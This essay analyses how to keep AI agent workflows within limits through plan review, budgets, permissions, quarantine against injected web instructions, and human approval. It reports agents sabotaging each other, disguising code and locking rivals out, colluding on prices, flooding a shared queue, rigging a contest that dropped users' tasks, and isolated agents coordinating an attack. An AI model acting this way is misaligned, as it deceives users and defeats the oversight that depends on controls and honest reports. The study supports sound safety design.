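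Drexler argued that people need to understand an AI system's proposals more than the process that produced them. A plan has to call for concrete actions, which makes it readable at a basic level, and evaluators can favour plans with clear explanations that survive scrutiny. OpenAI reports no evidence so far of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning, but Drexler's argument is meant to hold even if such codes appear.

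This approach works well when people can check the proposal without knowing how it was produced. If the Lisbon plan names a hotel, a price and a date, the traveller can phone the hotel and ask about steps at the entrance. The hotel's answer would be just as useful if the planner's reasoning were nonsense. The decline in monitorability makes the approach attractive because it doesn't depend on models continuing to write down their thoughts.

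Radhakrishnan's experiment also offers some support, because separate contexts reduced the influence of a misleading suggestion without anyone having to find it in the reasoning. A critic that isn't given the planner's prompt may have the same advantage.

But Drexler's answer assumes that the actions will match the proposal, and in Oota's tests they often didn't. Drexler does call for separate monitoring while agents carry out a plan, but if the plan only says "find a suitable hotel", a monitor that sees a booking can't tell whether the agent checked the entrance or guessed. The monitor needs either a more detailed plan or a reliable record of what the agent did.

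Clear explanations are also a weaker safeguard than Drexler suggests. In the hint tests, models wrote plausible arguments for answers they had chosen because of the hint. An evaluator who rewards good explanations may therefore just select the plans with the most persuasive ones. Scrutiny helps much more when evaluators check the explanation against the facts, such as by phoning the hotel, than when they ask whether the argument sounds right.

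A proposal can pass every check and still contain a bad choice. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to prefer a particular hotel, and the hotel is accessible, available and within the budget. The traveller finds nothing wrong with the plan but pays €200 more than necessary, because the planner never listed the cheaper hotel next door. The planner's reasoning might reveal this if it is faithful. Drexler's competing planners might reveal it too, as long as they don't all read the same page.

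## What keeps a workflow within its limits when a model plans it?

Agents often depart from the plans they write, so approving a plan does little by itself to limit what they do. A traveller could write "spend no more than €1,500" in the prompt, and a good model would usually comply, but it might misread the instruction or lose it when software summarises a long conversation. A prepaid card with €1,500 on it is a firmer limit, because the bank declines any payment that exceeds the balance, whatever the model does.

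The card enforces the limit that the prompt only states. Anthropic offers developers both stated and enforced limits on computing costs. A task budget gives the model a running count of its remaining tokens, which it uses to pace itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap", since Claude may go over if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing.

A session budget is an enforced limit. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform adds up what a session has cost and stops sending new requests to the model once the total reaches the limit. Requests already under way still finish, so a session with a limit of 50 cents might stop at 53. When several agents share a budget, each can overshoot by one request. Suppose 20 agents each have a request under way that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 5,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, each request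 costs $1.80, so the session could end up as much as $36 over its limit.

Even an enforced limit covers only what the program measures. A session budget counts tokens, web searches and running time but not purchases, so an agent with a $5 budget could still book a €1,500 hotel. The budget could also run out after the agent had booked the flights but before it had booked the hotel, and the session would pause until someone raised or removed the limit. A task budget gives the model a chance to finish neatly or report its progress. Anthropic recommends combining it with a hard limit on the length of each response.

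### Who decides the next step

People can arrange a workflow in three ways. They can fix the steps themselves and use models only to carry them out. They can have a model write a script that a program then runs, as in Claude Code's dynamic workflows. Or they can let the model choose each step after seeing the previous result.

| Who decides the next step | What people can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
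|---|---|---|
| Code that a person wrote | The steps run in the set order, including any checks and approvals | A model may do a step badly |
| A script that a model wrote | The script runs as written, and people can read it first | The script may lack a necessary step, or a model may do a step badly |
| The model, after each result | Only outside limits, such as permissions and budgets | The model may skip, repeat or add steps, or stop early |

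*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary code should handle the control flow, meaning the loops, branches and order of steps. One of its examples is a task to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A three-line loop will go through all eight, whereas a model in charge of the loop might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop too soon.

A better model makes such mistakes less often, but they remain possible because it samples each decision from a range of options. The task with eight pages takes 17 decisions: eight to fetch, eight to summarise and one to write the report. Even if the model made each decision correctly 99% of the time, it would get all 17 right only about 84% of the time.

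The same argument applies to rules. Qi and colleagues print the instructions for one of their agents, which adds features to a program and must follow a long list of rules about naming, testing and saving its work. They report that models follow such rules less reliably as the list grows, and tend to skip procedural rules first, such as running an automatic code check before saving a change. If the surrounding program runs the check and rejects any change that fails, the check doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

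Qi and colleagues tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer. On tasks that involved a web browser, several applications or the operating system, their agent succeeded 86.8% of the time with at most 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model inside their agent, scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. Since both used the same model, the gain must come from the software around it. It's less clear that the gain comes from having the software choose the steps, because they report no test in which the model chose them and the rest of the software stayed the same.

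Qi and colleagues also object to plans that models write. A program will carry out a plan even if it is wrong or incomplete, so in their view the unreliable decision has only moved to an earlier stage. This is a good reason to check a new script before running it, and a person or an automatic test can do so because the script stays the same during the run. Their own system relies on this kind of check. A model can write a new function, but the program adopts it only if it passes a set of tests, and then runs it like any other code. This suggests that proper testing matters more than who wrote the code.

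Qi and colleagues accept that tasks with no known structure, such as open-ended research, may go better when a model steers them. Even then, a program can limit the number of steps and decide when to stop, while the model chooses each step. A search for security flaws could work this way, since nobody knows in advance where the flaws are.

### Limits on what subagents can do

When a model writes the plan, the most useful limits are those that hold whatever the plan contains. Permissions are the simplest example. A read-only subagent, such as the document reviewer that Anthropic describes, could not correct a mistake even if the orchestrator instructed it to.

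In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, subagents work under the user's permission rules. Anthropic says that in auto mode, Claude Code also marks the instructions a script gives a subagent as text the script produced, and the classifier that reviews the subagent's actions doesn't count them as requests from the user. Otherwise, Claude could write "the user wants you to delete these files" in a script, and the classifier might treat that as permission.

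Claude Code uses both advice and enforced caps to limit the size of a run. Users can choose a guideline for how many agents Claude should aim for, which Claude Code passes on as "advice, not a cap". Separate caps limit how many agents a run can start. Claude Code also shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is heading for more than 1.5 million tokens. That many tokens would cost between $12 and $60 at Fable 5.2's prices, depending on how many the agents read and how many they write. The warning doesn't stop the run, and users who have turned on the ultracode setting don't see it.

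A workflow can also give each subagent its own copy of a project's files, so agents can't overwrite each other's work. A bad edit stays in one copy until someone merges it into the shared version, which makes merging a good time to run tests or ask for approval. But this isolates only the files, so an agent can still send an email if it has a tool for that.

Agents that read web pages or messages from strangers need a different restriction, because the text may contain instructions meant to mislead them. Anthropic recommends what it calls quarantine, which bars these agents from high-privilege actions and leaves those actions to other agents. For the Lisbon trip, the agent that reads hotel pages wouldn't have the credit card, so it couldn't follow an instruction on a page to book a room immediately.

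The booking agent still acts on what the hotel agent reports. A misleading page could lead the hotel agent to report a false price or claim that the entrance has no steps. In an experiment by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have noticed the contradictions, but nobody had told it that a scout might be unreliable. As that scout lied more often, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. A workflow could reduce this risk by having the hotel agent return only a name, a date and a price, which ordinary software could compare with the booking site before payment.

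### Where people place approval

A person who designs a workflow can guarantee that it will wait for approval before it acts, but few designers seem to do so. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public workflows for n8n, an automation platform where users connect language models to email, databases and other services. They traced what happens between a model's output and an action in an outside service.

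| Between the model's output and an outside action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| A person approves | 2.8% |
| Only automatic steps, such as a condition or a parser | 41.8% |
| Nothing | 26.5% |
| No outside action found | 22.7% |
| No traceable model step | 6.2% |

Among the 4,268 workflows in which a model's output could reach an outside service, about 4% included human approval and 37% had no detectable intermediate check. A workflow counted as having approval if any of its paths included it, so some actions on other paths may have gone ahead without it. The automatic checks aren't always much of a safeguard either, since a parser that only converts the model's answer into another format would count as one.

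However, the method could miss informal approval. For example, one workflow drafts replies to incoming email and saves them in Gmail, so a person still has to send them. Tang and colleagues looked only at the design of public templates, many of which may be demonstrations. Companies may add approval steps when they adapt a template for real work.

Two of the templates show how approval can work well. In the first, a model drafts content and the workflow sends it to a person by Slack or email. If the person approves, the workflow publishes it. If nobody answers in time, the workflow passes the decision to a manager. Without a rule for this last case, which is easy to forget, a workflow might wait forever or publish anyway.

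In the second template, a model reads invoices. Code looks for duplicates and compares each invoice with earlier records, and only ambiguous cases go to a person, which saves the reviewer's attention for cases where it should help. But Tang and colleagues point out that the automatic checks don't compare the extracted details with the original invoice. If the model misreads €150 as €510 and nothing else looks odd, the mistake may never reach a person.

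### Small stakes and separate evaluation

Permissions and budgets limit the damage from a mistake. Drexler hoped to make unreliable models useful in the same way. In *Role Architectures*, he relies on low stakes for each step and on separate evaluation, and he notes that extra checks are cheap when they require computing time instead of salaries.

Suppose an agent makes ten bookings of €150 each, and 5% of its choices are bad. If a separate checker catches 80% of the bad ones before payment, 1% of all bookings are bad and still go through. The expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × €150 = €15, and if the errors are independent, the traveller has almost no chance of losing the whole €1,500. But if the agent has the wrong dates and the checker uses the same wrong dates, all ten bookings are useless. Booking in small steps limits the loss in that case only if someone notices the mistake after the first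 few.

One reader of Drexler's post on open agencies raised a broader objection, arguing that even if every person and agent in the system had mostly good intentions, the system's structure could still push it towards harm, for example because each part would benefit from a larger budget. Another reader replied that agents' messages leave a record, so people would eventually catch a model that lied and stop using it. The first reader answered that the concern was how the whole system behaved, not whether any one agent lied.

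Others compared this to a company that does harm although decent people work there. They also noted that developers can set budgets and deadlines for a single agent too. The second point seems right. A spending limit works the same way for one agent as for ten, so it isn't a reason to divide the work into roles.

Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents give some support to the objection about whole systems. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A critic examining any single request would probably have found low stakes and nothing wrong. A cap on each agent's requests might have kept the queue usable, but someone would have had to think about the total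 load.

In another experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Each seller pursued its assigned goal, but together they removed the competition that would have benefited buyers.

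### Three agents with incompatible instructions

A third experiment tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. Anthropic's researchers started three copies of the same model and told each to convert a Python program on a shared machine into a different language. At first, none knew the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some disguised their own code as another agent's.

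The researchers recorded whether each conflict ended by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; by a truce that all three accepted; or not at all. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, by various means |
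| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce |

In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. But some of the truces with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came only after one agent had locked the others out and then undone the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't always more cooperative, and that training each agent to behave well doesn't automatically make them coordinate well.

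This is only partly a case of well-behaved agents failing as a group. Their instructions were reasonable individually and impossible to satisfy together, but an agent that disguises harmful code isn't behaving well. With Mythos 5, the agents almost always reached a truce, which also suggests that better models can solve much of the problem. The researchers created the conflict on purpose, although they took the idea from behaviour they had seen in real use.

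Drexler's separate evaluation might have helped before the run began, since a person or program comparing the three instructions could easily have seen that they conflicted. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full administrative rights and could revoke the others' access. An agent that could edit the program but not manage accounts couldn't have revoked anyone's access, but it could still have overwritten the others' work, so permissions alone wouldn't have settled which language to use.

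A truce between agents can also take the decision away from people. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents lost and gave up the tasks their users had set, so those users would have got a result they hadn't asked for without having agreed to the contest.

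Anyone who relies on separate roles also has to enforce the separation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The critics and evaluators Drexler describes add much less protection if they can coordinate with the agents whose plans they judge.

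### Who answers for a step nobody wrote

Suppose the booking agent pays a non-refundable deposit to a hotel with stairs at the entrance. If a person designed the workflow, that person wrote the payment step and chose its conditions. If a model wrote the script, the traveller may have approved it without opening it, or may have approved only an earlier workflow, since auto mode prompts for approval only once. If the model chose each step as it went, no one knew in advance that it would make the payment.

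The agent can't be held responsible for the lost deposit, because it has no money of its own to refund it and, as Anthropic's researchers observe, agents have no reputation to lose. Responsibility most sensibly starts with whoever gave the agent the power to pay, because they could have set a lower limit or required approval. A traveller who gives an agent a card with €1,500 on it has accepted some risk of losing that money, even without approving each payment.

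Holding the user responsible is less fair when they had little chance of finding the mistake. Someone who approves a list of phases for a run with hundreds of agents can't check every action. The company that supplies the software decides whether a warning appears and which permission mode is the default, and it knows more about how its models fail. It should therefore bear part of the responsibility for harm that a better default would have prevented. The same applies to a developer who connects an agent to a payment system without a spending limit.

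One of Drexler's readers saw a practical benefit in holding users accountable. The reader estimated that checking every proposal with many models might take 10 to 20 times as much computing. A company has a reason to pay for that only if it would have to cover the losses from an agent's mistakes itself, rather than pass them on to customers.

Accountability also requires someone with the power to stop the work. The n8n template that passes an unanswered request to a manager at least makes clear who has to decide next. In Claude Code, an organisation can turn off dynamic workflows for all its staff, but someone has to stop any run already in progress separately.
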